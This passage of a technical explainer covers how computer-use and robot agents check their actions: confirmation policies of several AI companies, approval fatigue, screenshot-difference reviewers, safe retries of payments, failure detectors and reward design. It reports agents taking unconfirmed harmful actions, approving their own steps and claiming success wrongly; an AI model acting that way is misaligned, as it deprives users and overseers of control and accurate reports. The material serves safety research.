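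Giving a check different evidence, such as the accessibility tree or a fresh screenshot, is probably more useful than asking a second model about the same screenshot. Withholding the agent's explanation can also help. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) uses a verifier that judges finished runs from the user's instruction, the screenshots, the available page text and a list of actions, without access to the agent's reasoning or plans. A check before a click could similarly name the element under the mark before comparing it with the agent's stated target.

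Developers can measure how often two checks miss the same wrong clicks by running both on one labelled set. Suppose each check catches 80 of 100 wrong clicks. Both would miss about four of the same clicks if their errors were independent, and 20 if their errors were identical. The wrong clicks should come from the agent that the checks will guard, since random ones are easier to catch and could make the checks look more reliable than they are.

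## Asking a person to confirm

If automatic checks leave doubt, or a mistake would be very serious, the agent can ask a person before it acts. A person often knows things that no screenshot shows, such as which of two projects the team still uses. But confirmation prevents an error only if the agent asks about that action and the person notices what is wrong with it. Companies have mostly published figures on how often their agents ask, and the evidence on how often people notice errors is more discouraging.

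### Who decides when to ask

OpenAI's guide for developers sorts risky actions into three groups. The user must take over for the last step of changing a password, or to get past a browser's security warning. The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, sends a message, confirms a payment, installs software or changes who can access something. Permission in the original request is enough for logging in, uploading or moving files, and accepting other companies' "are you sure?" warnings. Pre-approving those warnings weakens a useful safeguard, because an agent that clicks Delete instead of Archive may get a warning from the website and could accept it without asking the user.

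The guide gives sample wording for the agent's instructions, so the model applies the rules itself unless the developer also writes code that blocks the action.

Google instead has its own safety system label each action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation, and the developer's program has to act on the label. Google lists seven categories that can trigger a label, including payments, messages, new accounts and changes to files. Developers can switch some of them off, though the system may still request confirmation. The sample code for asking the user only prints the reason and returns "CONTINUE", so an agent that uses it unchanged approves its own actions.

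Anthropic's tool for developers leaves confirmation to the application, and Anthropic advises against using it without human oversight for tasks that require perfect precision. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for Anthropic's own browser agent. In the manual mode of the newer side panel, Claude asks before each action, although the user can approve a whole website at once. In automatic mode, a safety check reviews each action and Claude asks only when needed. The third mode skips both the safety check and the requests for approval. In every mode, Claude still needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information, and it may not make purchases or permanently delete anything even if the user agrees. The guide doesn't say whether software or the model's training enforces those bans.

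When Claude controls a whole desktop, the user has to approve each application before Claude can use it. Anthropic relies on training to keep Claude from deleting files or moving money inside an approved application, and warns that the training sometimes fails.

A rule that the model applies itself also fails when a misreading makes an action look safer than it is. For example, an agent that reads "Delete" as "Archive" won't ask for confirmation. The same would happen if the agent itself assigned risk levels like WebGuard's. Google's separate safety system may make the same error if it relies on the same screenshot and the model's statement of intent. A harness that looks up the button in the page's code can still ask the user to confirm.

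OpenAI and Google both advise agents to do all the preparation first and ask just before the risky step. This helps catch misreadings, because the person can inspect the completed form on the screen. The older side panel of Claude in Chrome instead asks the user to approve a plan at the start. The user can then notice that the agent has misunderstood the request, but not that it will misread a screen it hasn't reached yet.

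### Operator's mistakes and how often it asked

The most detailed public figures are for OpenAI's Operator. Before adding any safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 tasks of the kind it expected users to request, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were potentially severe or at least partly irreversible:

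- It sent an email to the wrong person.
- In two cases, it removed labels from many emails at once.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service.

OpenAI doesn't say which of these errors began with a misread screen. Five errors in 100 tasks also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, compatible with a true rate from about 1.6% to 11%.

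OpenAI then trained Operator to ask before actions that affect the outside world. On 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, it asked in 92% of the cases where its policy required a question. OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. This is so close to 92% that OpenAI may have assumed users catch every error they are asked about.

The 92% also covers only actions on OpenAI's list. Under the company's current guide for developers, the email and the food order would clearly require confirmation. The medication reminder might count as a "medical-care action", but removing labels doesn't fit any category that always requires confirmation. An agent could follow the policy and still make two of the five serious mistakes without asking.

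OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that Operator's successor, released that July, asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases that required it, compared with 90.8% and 92.1% for two versions of Operator. OpenAI calls the 91.0% an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. Among the most critical actions, the new agent asked before 100% of financial transactions and changes to permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. None of these figures counts needless questions, so an agent could score 100% by asking before every action.

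Both products also had a software-enforced "watch mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as email, if the user became inactive or left the page. This kept a person nearby but didn't ensure that they were reading the screen.

These figures are old, and OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. Confirmation matters less when agents make fewer mistakes, but users who rarely see a mistake may also stop looking for one.

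### What the person contributes

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the user. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose an agent makes five serious errors per 100 tasks and asks about 92% of them, and the user catches a share *h* of the errors in those questions. The number that remain is

5 × (1 − 0.92*h*)

If users catch every error they are asked about, 0.4 errors remain, compared with 2.7 if they catch half. Training the agent to ask every time would lower the 2.7 only to 2.5, while helping users catch three quarters of the errors they are asked about would lower it to about 1.6.

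The calculation assumes that the agent is as likely to ask about its mistakes as about its correct actions. This probably overestimates how often it asks about misreadings, because a misread label can make an action look like it needs no confirmation. If the agent asked about only half of its errors, 2.5 would remain even if users caught every error they were asked about.

### Why people approve mistakes

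People pay less attention to a warning after they have dismissed it many times without harm. Psychologists call this habituation, and when the warnings are requests for permission, it is often called approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent that asks before it runs commands, approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless. To test whether they were, the company had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the experiment replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

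At a catch rate of 13.6%, about 4.3 of the five errors in the illustration would remain. An agent that asks before every click would make 50 requests in a single 50-click task.

The 13.6% is not a rate for screen agents. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and a shell command is harder to judge than a question about a payment. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was introducing an automatic check to replace most of these requests.

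That check, a classifier that reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had caught only six of the 116 it allowed, so using both would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. As with a second automatic check, adding a person helps only if the person catches errors that the other check misses, and people rarely did in this experiment.

People do object to some requests, and users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may find a plan easier to judge than a command, or have more opinions about it. Either way, the contrast suggests asking fewer questions and making each one worth reading. Anthropic has moved in this direction by making the automatic check the default, first in Claude Code and then in most of its apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

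The cost rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a question takes 20 seconds of someone's time, worth about $0.17 at $30 an hour, and 5% of the actions they are asked to confirm are wrong. If the person catches half the errors, asking is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $6.70. If they catch 13.6%, the threshold rises to about $24.50. Both figures leave out needless refusals and the time the agent spends waiting.

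The second reason people miss errors is that the agent writes the question. If it has misread the screen, its summary repeats the misreading. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Operator to delete all emails labeled "GitHub Notifications". Operator replies that it has selected them and asks whether to proceed. According to OpenAI's description, the screenshot shows GitHub notifications and a team meeting email, with two emails selected. The question doesn't mention the meeting email, so the user has to look at the screen to see whether it will be deleted.

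### What a useful question shows

OpenAI tells developers that a confirmation should explain the action, the risk and how the agent will apply the change. When the agent is about to share sensitive data, the confirmation should also name the data, the recipient and the purpose. An agent can meet all of these sensible requirements with a fluent description of the wrong target. Google's sample response requests confirmation with the reason "Must check check-box", which doesn't identify the box or explain what ticking it would do.

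The harness should instead build the question from evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's reading. Suppose a user asks the agent to delete "atlas-test", and the agent is about to click the bin icon in the row for "atlas". The table compares two possible questions.

| | Written by the agent | Built by the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "The test project" | The project "atlas", from the page's code |
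| Exact values | None | 214 files, last changed today |
| Consequence | "This will remove it" | Permanent deletion, with no trash folder |
| Image | None | The whole row at full resolution, with the click marked |

The user would probably approve the first and stop at the second, especially if the second also repeats the original request to delete "atlas-test". The image has to include the project's name, and the mark has to show where the harness will actually click, as the verifier's red circle does.

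Sometimes the agent makes the error when reading an earlier screen. Suppose it reads $1,480 on an invoice as $1,430 and types that into a payment form. The form, the page's code and the agent's summary will all show $1,430. A person can spot the mistake only if the confirmation request also shows the original amount, cropped from the invoice and placed next to the form.

The screen can also change before the person answers. A value that changes once an hour has about an 8% chance of changing during a five-minute wait. In Google's sample instructions, the model gets the latest screen after the user confirms. The harness should also compare that screen with the one the person approved, and ask again if the target or an important value has changed. If nobody answers, the agent should not take an irreversible action.

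These recommendations follow from how the errors arise, but they still need testing. Anthropic's method would work well. Researchers could plant wrong targets among ordinary requests, then compare how many people catch them with each kind of question.

### Training an agent to ask

Training an agent to recognise when it needs to ask can also reduce needless questions. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) did this for phones, computers and tablets in *VeriOS*. They collected 622 screenshots and sorted them into five types: normal screens, screens with several valid choices, requests with missing information, disturbances such as pop-ups, and sensitive actions such as sharing a location. For every type except normal screens, annotators also wrote a suitable question and the user's answer.

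The training splits each example into two tasks. In the first, the model uses the instruction and the screenshot to name the type of situation and write a question. In the second, it also gets the question and the answer, and chooses the action. The model learns both tasks from examples, one directly after the other. In the reinforcement learning that follows, half the reward is for the right type and question, and half is for the right action. In use, the agent may ask once per step and must then act.

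The table shows how often the resulting agent chose the right action, compared with the best of the 13 existing agents in the test.

| Situation | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | VeriOS-Agent-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid choices | 16.7% | 47.6% |
| Missing information | 21.4% | 73.2% |
| Pop-up or other disturbance | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| Sensitive action | 77.8% | 94.1% |
| Normal screen | 72.0% | 70.1% |

The agent improved greatly where it needed help and lost little on normal screens. The overall gain is less certain. Wu and colleagues report a rise from 54.0% to 73.8%, but weighting the scores in the table by category sizes inferred from the other agents' results gives a final score of only about 70%. The test was also small, with 187 screenshots by the same calculation, of which only 14 were missing information.

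VeriOS decides whether to ask the user based on the type of situation, which existing agents identified correctly only 47% to 61% of the time. A smaller version of VeriOS reached 80%. But the method does not measure how uncertain the agent is about what the screen shows. If a blurred 8 looks like a 0 on an otherwise ordinary page, the agent will probably classify the screen as normal and continue. The users' answers in the test were also always correct, because annotators had written them in advance.

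Other agents ask a person for help when they are unsure. Wu and colleagues describe OS-Kairos, which scores its confidence in each action and calls for a person when the score is too low, and GEM, which calls for a person when a screen looks unlike its training data. They object that such agents hand over the task without explaining what information they need.

### Asking when several options remain

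KnowNo (2023) lets a robot ask when it is uncertain and gives the person specific options. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability. The robot discards the unlikely ones, then goes ahead if one option is left or asks the person to choose if there are several.

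The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. For each of *n* examples, the program calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct option. It sorts these values and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the error rate the user accepts. If that value is *q̂*, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q̂*.

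With 99 examples and an accepted error rate of 10%, *q̂* is the 90th smallest value. Suppose it is 0.8, so the cutoff is 0.2. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If the plastic bowl has 0.85 and the metal bowl 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead. The remaining options include the correct one at least 90% of the time, provided that new tasks resemble the examples. Like SafeGround's error limit, this guarantee holds only on average.

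KnowNo also assumes the robot has perceived the scene correctly. The language model works from a text description of the objects, so its probabilities reflect uncertainty about the instruction, not the camera image. If the vision system reports a full glass as empty, every option is based on that mistake, and the robot may confidently choose to lift the glass quickly.

Later methods, including SafeGround and CORA, have applied related calibration closer to perception. A robot could similarly pass on the vision system's uncertainty by listing "the glass is empty" and "the glass is full" as separate possibilities. If it can't rule out either, it can ask a person whether the glass is full, although a small test lift might answer that without interrupting anyone.

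## Checking what the last action did

Checking the result of one action also helps an agent avoid a mistake in the next. Suppose a page lets the user tick a project and then press a Delete button. An agent that has to delete "atlas-test" ticks "atlas", the live project, by mistake. Its next click can hit the Delete button as intended and still destroy the wrong project. To prevent this, the agent has to check which box it ticked before it clicks Delete.

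### Predict, observe, compare

Before acting, the agent writes down what should change. It acts, waits for the screen to settle, then takes a new screenshot and checks whether that change happened. If so, it continues. Otherwise it tries again, goes back or stops. The VeriGUI agent in *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) writes a prediction with every action and states on its next turn whether the action worked.

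The prediction has to be specific enough that a wrong action would make it false. An agent that means to select atlas-test should predict that the box next to atlas-test is ticked and no other, because "a box is now ticked" would be true whichever project it ticked.

*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which, as in Anthropic's batches, a success mark means only that the computer delivered the input. The harness therefore returns the mark with a new image of the window, taken after a short delay. To check a saved document, the agent can read the file itself, including its cell values and fonts.

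Some effects take time to appear. The reviewer in *EchoPath* (2026) labels each step as succeeded, progressed, pending or blocked. For example, a step has progressed if a Save dialog has opened but the file isn't saved yet.

### Reviewing the difference between two screenshots

Many agents divide the work among a planner, an operator that carries out each step, and a reviewer that compares the screenshots from before and after it. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, examined 223 failed desktop tasks and blamed 61 of them on the reviewer. In 43 of those 61, the reviewer had missed or misidentified what changed on the screen. Their method, Evidence-First Reflection or EFR, establishes what changed before it asks whether the action worked:

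1. A program converts both screenshots to greyscale and compares them pixel by pixel. It draws numbered red boxes around the regions that differ, and a blue circle where the agent clicked.
2. A vision-language model describes the change in each box and labels irrelevant ones, such as the clock, as noise. The prompt gives the click's coordinates but not its purpose, so that the model reports what happened and not what the agent hoped for.
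3. The program removes the boxes labelled as noise. The model then receives the images, the descriptions and the intended action, and gives a verdict. A means that the action worked or made progress, B that it failed because of a grounding error, and C that the action itself was wrong.

After a grounding error (B), the agent can try the same action in a better place, but after a wrong action (C), it needs a new plan. EFR relies on the model to tell these two errors apart, and Ma and colleagues don't report how often it does so correctly.

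They do report the effect on whole tasks. The table shows success rates with an ordinary reviewer and with EFR, averaged over three runs.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-32B | 37.8% → 44.9% | 29.0% → 34.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.4% → 38.4% | 31.6% → 37.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.4% → 59.7% | 47.4% → 52.9% |
| Seed-1.8 | 44.9% → 49.2% | 48.2% → 51.3% |

With GUI-Owl on OSWorld-Verified, the reviewer's average accuracy rose from 80.4% to 87.5%, and its errors accounted for 27 of 199 failures. Tasks took about 15% longer on average. Most of the gain came from describing the changes before judging them. In a separate comparison, the boxes alone raised success from 37.9% to 38.1%. Describing first gave 42.1% without the boxes and 44.8% with them. When the model judged from the descriptions without the images, success fell to 34.3%, lower than with the ordinary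 reviewer.

Even at 87.5% accuracy, a 20-step task has 2.5 wrong verdicts on average. Some are false alarms that waste a step, but others miss damage. In one task, the agent typed a course into the right cell of a timetable and accidentally deleted the contents of other cells. The ordinary reviewer checked the target cell and approved the edit. EFR detected the missing text, and the agent undid the edit and tried again. A good prediction therefore also covers what should not change.

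EFR made a different mistake when an agent had to export a picture as "export.jpg" but saved it as "export.jpg.jpg". The model detected the extra ending but classified it as harmless. *EchoPath* guards against this by telling its reviewer not to accept an exact text edit just because the result contains the requested text. A program that lists the files in the folder would find the error without visual judgement.

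In a third task, EFR correctly reported that a drag had moved a slide's text instead of its table. The planner didn't undo the move, and the agent later saved the slide with the error in it.

Qian (2026), in *VisCritic*, trained a separate model to compare the two screenshots, which adds only 66 milliseconds per step. The model classifies each action as a success or one of four failures: no effect, wrong target, page error or timeout. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly reported successes, was 84.6%, compared with 66.2% for a critic that relied on text descriptions of the expected change. Qian warns that VisCritic can miss small changes in text, such as a counter going from 3 to 4. An agent making a payment needs to notice a wrong digit. EFR's pixel comparison is more likely to flag the digit, but it uses greyscale images, so it could miss a change of colour that leaves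 the brightness the same.

### When trying again is dangerous

In another of Ma and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript. It clicked next to the 2, and a thin text cursor appeared. The ordinary reviewer did not detect the cursor and marked the click as failed, so the agent clicked the same spot four times. Repeated clicks in a text document only waste time, but four clicks on a Pay button could submit four payments.

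A payment can go through without any visible change on the screen if the shop's server is slow or its reply gets lost. *EchoPath* tells its reviewer to mark a step as blocked if the screen is unchanged. EFR's prompt allows the model to assume success in the occasional case where a correct click changes nothing visible, such as choosing a colour before drawing. With a payment, an agent following *EchoPath*'s rule may pay twice, and one following EFR's may leave the bill unpaid.

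Whether repeating an action does harm depends on the action. Choosing "Archived" from a list twice has the same result as choosing it once. Clicking a switch twice returns it to its original setting, and clicking Send twice may send two messages.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tells agents to check whether the first attempt took effect before repeating any action that creates, sends, charges or deploys something, because a timeout doesn't prove that the action failed. If the action is irreversible, the agent should repeat it only after confirming that the first attempt had no effect. If it can't confirm this, it should refer the case to a person or report the result as uncertain.

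The agent also has to look in the right place and wait long enough. In one of the paper's test tools, a post can take up to three minutes to appear in a list, so its absence after ten seconds is only weak evidence that posting failed. For a payment, the order history or the bank's list of transactions is better evidence than a frozen checkout page.

Software that contacts a payment service directly can more safely repeat a request by using an idempotency key, a unique string sent with the original request and any repeats. According to *Idempotent requests*, from the payment company Stripe, its server saves the first result for each key and returns it whenever the same key arrives again. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that this protects the customer from a second charge even if the first payment succeeded and only the reply was lost. The saved result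 may be an error, in which case repeating the request is safe but won't complete the payment.

The key works only if the agent reuses it. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one after a simulated timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the extra key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key all 40 times. It seems safer to have the harness store the key and attach it automatically.

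An agent that clicks Pay on a web page normally can't supply an idempotency key, so to avoid paying twice it depends on the shop's own protection and on checking whether the first payment went through before it tries again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) notes that checking before each retry still leaves a small window for duplicates. The first payment may go through just after the agent has looked for it.

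### SAFE: an alarm during the movement

A robot's action takes seconds, so a detector can look for signs of failure while the action is still running. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that works like the probes for clicks but reads internal features from the last layer of a vision-language-action model. The paper reports that these features often look different when a task is going wrong, and that the difference is partly the same across tasks.

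The researchers trained a small network on recordings of successful and failed runs, labelled only by how each run ended. In one version, the network turns the features at each step into a number between 0 and 1 and adds it to a running total. The detector raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold that changes during the run. They calibrated the threshold on successful runs to limit false alarms, assuming, as usual, that new runs resemble the calibration runs.

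The simulated tests used ten long tasks from LIBERO and eight from SimplerEnv, another simulator. For the real tests, the researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks with a Franka robot arm. The table gives AUROC for the running-total version. In every test, some tasks were absent from training.

| Test | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average | 0.81 | 0.78 |
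| Real robot | 0.87 | 0.64 |

On new tasks with the real robot, the method was not far above chance, although it did better than the others tested. The researchers suspect this is because the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. The limit on false alarms also didn't hold reliably on new tasks. In three of five test settings, successful runs set off alarms more often than the threshold was supposed to allow.

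*VLA-FAIL* (2026) presents a detector that needs no examples of failure and adds less than a millisecond per step. By comparison, sampling ten possible movements to see whether they agree makes π0 about 1.5 times slower and a related model, π0-FAST, 2.2 times slower. The paper notes that such delays can themselves disturb the robot's movement.

To judge how early SAFE's alarms came, people watched the failed runs and marked when they would have stepped in. SAFE often raised the alarm before that point. With π0-FAST in LIBERO, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector was probably responding to a difficult task or starting scene, not to a mistake. An alarm this early is especially useful because there is nothing to undo yet. But the researchers never had the robot stop or change course after an alarm, so they didn't measure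 any effect on task success.

### Guardian: learning from altered successes

Robot recordings mostly show successes, and collecting failures is slow and sometimes dangerous. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) created examples of failure from successful runs. In simulation, they changed the movement so that the gripper didn't close, missed the object, picked up the wrong one or put an object in the wrong place. They couldn't change the movement in real recordings, so they either changed the instruction so that it no longer matched the recording, or replaced the final image with the first one to imitate a robot that had made no progress.

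Guardian is an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on more than 36,000 examples, about half of them successes. After each part of a task, Guardian compares images from before and after, writes out its reasoning and decides whether the robot succeeded. It also checks the robot's plan before the robot starts.

Guardian judged completed steps correctly 86%, 77% and 85% of the time on three sets of real-world examples it had not trained on. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, scored 80%, 77% and 79%. Across four test sets, Guardian recognised 91% of successes and 76% of failures. It caught 96% of the cases where nothing had changed, but only 61% of those where the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. Pacaud and colleagues traced most of its mistakes to wrong descriptions of the images rather than faulty reasoning about them, so Guardian shares some weaknesses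 with the robots it checks.

They then added it to a robot system that could retry a failed step up to three times. The simulation covered ten tasks. In the real trials, a UR5 arm packed food, arranged fruit and stacked cups. In half of these trials, a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one.

| Checker | Simulation | Real robot, undisturbed | Real robot, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
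| None | 45% | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Same model before training | 49% | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Trained, without written reasoning | 51% | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Guardian | 54% | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Guardian helped most when someone interfered, because a robot without a checker continues as if nothing had happened. The untrained model also helped when someone interfered, but it made the robot worse in undisturbed trials, as poor critics did for screen agents. Some of the gain may come from Guardian's checks of the plan rather than its checks of the result, since these totals combine the two.

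On a powerful graphics processor, a check takes 4.3 seconds with written reasoning and 0.7 seconds without it. If the model has learned from examples that include reasoning, leaving the reasoning out of the check lowers accuracy on completed steps only from 83% to 81%. But even the fast version judges a step after the robot has finished it.

### A successful movement for the wrong task

A robot can move smoothly and grip firmly but still do the wrong task, such as turning a pink block to the right when the instruction was to turn it left. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) built a detector for such failures. They paired recordings of successful runs with instructions for a different task of the same type, so the detector had to compare the movement with the instruction. The detector adds three small classifiers to different layers of a vision-language model and combines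 their votes with the model's own answer.

In simulation, the detector was right 90.6% of the time, but it still accepted about 13% of the runs that did the wrong task. In another simulator, it caught 89% of 400 failures, mostly bad grasps and similar control errors. That test contained no successes, so a detector that called every run a failure would have scored 100%.

Real recordings were harder for the detector, which was right 74% of the time after further training on them. It accepted about 20% of the mismatched runs and rejected about 30% of the correct ones. A general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 75% without special training. When Pacaud and colleagues tested the published version of I-FailSense on their three real-world sets, it scored between 43% and 53%, about as well as guessing. A developer would need to retrain it on recordings from the robot it will monitor.

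### When the alarm comes too late

An alarm prevents harm only if the failure becomes detectable while the robot can still respond. Suppose a robot believes a full glass is empty, lifts it quickly and tilts it over a laptop. Guardian would examine the scene after the step and find the water already spilled. A detector like SAFE could react sooner, but it gets new features only between chunks of movement. If the camera can't show the water, those features may contain no sign of trouble until the spill begins.

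Stopping can also cause the spill. If the glass is moving at 0.3 metres per second and the robot stops it within a tenth of a second, the water's surface tilts by about 17 degrees, and the glass in the earlier example spills at about 8 degrees.

The robot therefore needs a first step that it can undo and that would reveal the error. The small test lift does both, because a full glass of that size weighs roughly 400 grams more than an empty one. If the glass is too heavy to be empty, the robot can put it down or carry it slowly and upright.

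A screen agent can often try an action once and check the result before repeating it. If it has to delete 200 emails, it can move one to the trash, check that it was the right kind of email, and then move the rest. It can't test a single bank transfer this way, so it has to find any error before it clicks.

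## Training agents to check when the stakes are high

A developer can leave verification to the harness or train the agent to do it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. The simplest reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, which does little to encourage care.

Suppose an agent can't tell which of two bin icons belongs to "atlas-test". A random click has a 50% chance of earning the reward, and stopping to ask earns nothing, so training favours clicking even though half of those clicks delete the live project. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved the same point for language models answering test questions, where "I don't know" is never the best answer under right-or-wrong grading. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

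A success reward can still teach an agent to check before acting, but only if the check raises the success rate after accounting for the steps it uses. For example, zooming in before a click might raise the chance that the click is right from 95% to 99%. If the extra step also creates a 5% chance that the agent runs out of steps, the success rate falls to about 94%, and training discourages the zoom. The calculation is the same whether a wrong click opens the wrong menu or deletes a project, because both receive zero reward.

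Learning from demonstrations has a different weakness. Most demonstrations show people completing tasks, so they contain few failed clicks and few examples of how to recover from one. In VeriGUI, training a small model only on successful steps raised how often it chose the right next action from 31.2% to 42.6%, but lowered how often it chose the right recovery after a failed action from 35.0% to 29.7%. Robot recordings also contain few failures, so Guardian makes failed examples out of successful ones.

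### VeriGUI: noticing that nothing happened

VeriGUI is a phone agent that *Don't Act Blindly* presents in two sizes, with three and seven billion parameters. On each turn it produces four things:

1. **Thinking.** The agent compares the screen with the effect it predicted on the previous turn. If the last action failed, it works out why.
2. **Verification.** It gives a verdict on the last action, either SUCCESS or NO_CHANGE.
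3. **Action.** It chooses the next click, scroll or text entry.
4. **Expected effect.** It predicts what the action will change, and tests this prediction on the next turn.

In one example, the agent has waited five seconds for a recording to start playing, but the screen still shows the search page. It gives the verdict NO_CHANGE, concludes that the recording won't load by itself, and types the title into the search bar.

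The first stage of training uses written examples, 30% of which are synthetic failures. To make one, the researchers take the screen from before an action and pair it with a history in which the agent has already acted but made a plausible mistake, such as using slightly wrong coordinates or tapping the wrong element. The model learns to answer NO_CHANGE and correct the mistake. GPT-4o wrote the mistakes and the reasoning.

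The second stage uses reinforcement learning on the same material, so it needs no live phone. The agent gains a point for a correct action and loses one for a wrong action. If the action is correct, it also earns up to half a point for predicting an effect similar to one that GPT-4o wrote. The reward for its verdict, which counts at half weight, is as follows:

| Verdict | The action had worked | The action had failed |
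|---|---|---|
| SUCCESS | +1 | −2 |
| NO_CHANGE | −0.5 | +1 |

The researchers call the −2 case a hallucination and the −0.5 case a miss. Their "miss" is a success that the agent failed to recognise, so it is a false alarm rather than an undetected error.

They tested recovery on new examples made the same way. The loop rate is how often an agent repeats the failed action, and the recovery rate is how often its next action matches the recorded correct one.

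| Model | Loop rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.0% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| VeriGUI-3B | 24.3% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 43.3% | 10.7% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4% | 45.5% |
| VeriGUI-7B | 15.6% | 52.5% |

VeriGUI recovered most often, though UI-TARS and both commercial models repeated themselves less often. The table may understate how often the commercial models recovered, because the test counts a sensible action as a failure if it differs from the recorded one. The test covers only failed actions, so it doesn't measure how often VeriGUI mistakes a successful action for a failed one.

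Most of the improvement came from adding synthetic failures to the written examples, which raised the smaller model's recovery rate from 29.7% to 45.5%. Reinforcement learning with the action reward alone gave 44.9%, adding the verdict reward gave 48.1%, and adding the effect reward gave 51.1%. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the uneven penalties from the effect of simply rewarding verdicts.

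On AndroidWorld, which runs real apps, VeriGUI-7B completed 25.1% of tasks, compared with 14.9% for the model it was built from and 22.7% for the next-best open agent tested. Its lead over that agent is only about three tasks. In a separate measurement, each step took 2.4 seconds instead of 1.3.

The method assumes that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged, which is often true on phones. The researchers cite a study of 1,265 task runs in which repeated, ineffective actions accounted for 72.3% of failures. But these failures are mostly harmless. A tap that hits Delete instead of Archive changes the screen, and VeriGUI's training contains no such case. Even its synthetic taps on a wrong element, about a fifth of its training failures, are paired with an unchanged screen. The agent might still notice the deletion, because it is supposed to compare the screen with its prediction. But it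 could score perfectly in training by learning only to recognize an unchanged screen. The researchers acknowledge that unintended navigation and crashes are outside the method's scope.

### How sure the penalties require the agent to be

The verdict reward implies a confidence threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the last action worked, and hold the other parts of the reward fixed. The two verdicts then earn, on average:

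SUCCESS: *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2

NO_CHANGE: (1 − *p*) − 0.5*p* = 1 − 1.5*p*

SUCCESS earns more when 4.5*p* is greater than 3, so the agent should declare success whenever it is more than two thirds sure. If the penalty for a hallucinated success is *H* instead of 2, the threshold becomes

*p* > (1 + *H*) / (2.5 + *H*)

| Required confidence | Penalty *H* |
|---|---|
| 66.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 12.5 |
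| 99% | 147.5 |
| 99.9% | 1,497.5 |

Requiring the agent to be two-thirds sure is reasonable if a mistake wastes a few seconds. But suppose an agent has to back up a project before deleting it. If it wrongly believes that the backup worked, it destroys $500 of work. If it wrongly believes that the backup failed, it spends a dollar's worth of time making another. It should therefore be 99.8% sure before it continues, which would require a penalty of 749. The same penalty on every step would make the agent doubt routine clicks and repeat them, so the penalty has to grow with the stakes.

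The penalty for a false alarm sometimes has to be raised too. If an agent wrongly decides that a payment failed, it may pay twice. When both errors can do serious harm, the agent needs a third verdict, "unsure". Under VeriGUI's numbers, an "unsure" verdict that earned nothing would never be worth giving, because the better of the other two verdicts always has an expected reward of at least zero. In Kalai and colleagues' formula, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), so answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above *t*. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9. With that penalty for both errors, "unsure" would be the best verdict whenever *p* is between 10% and 90%.

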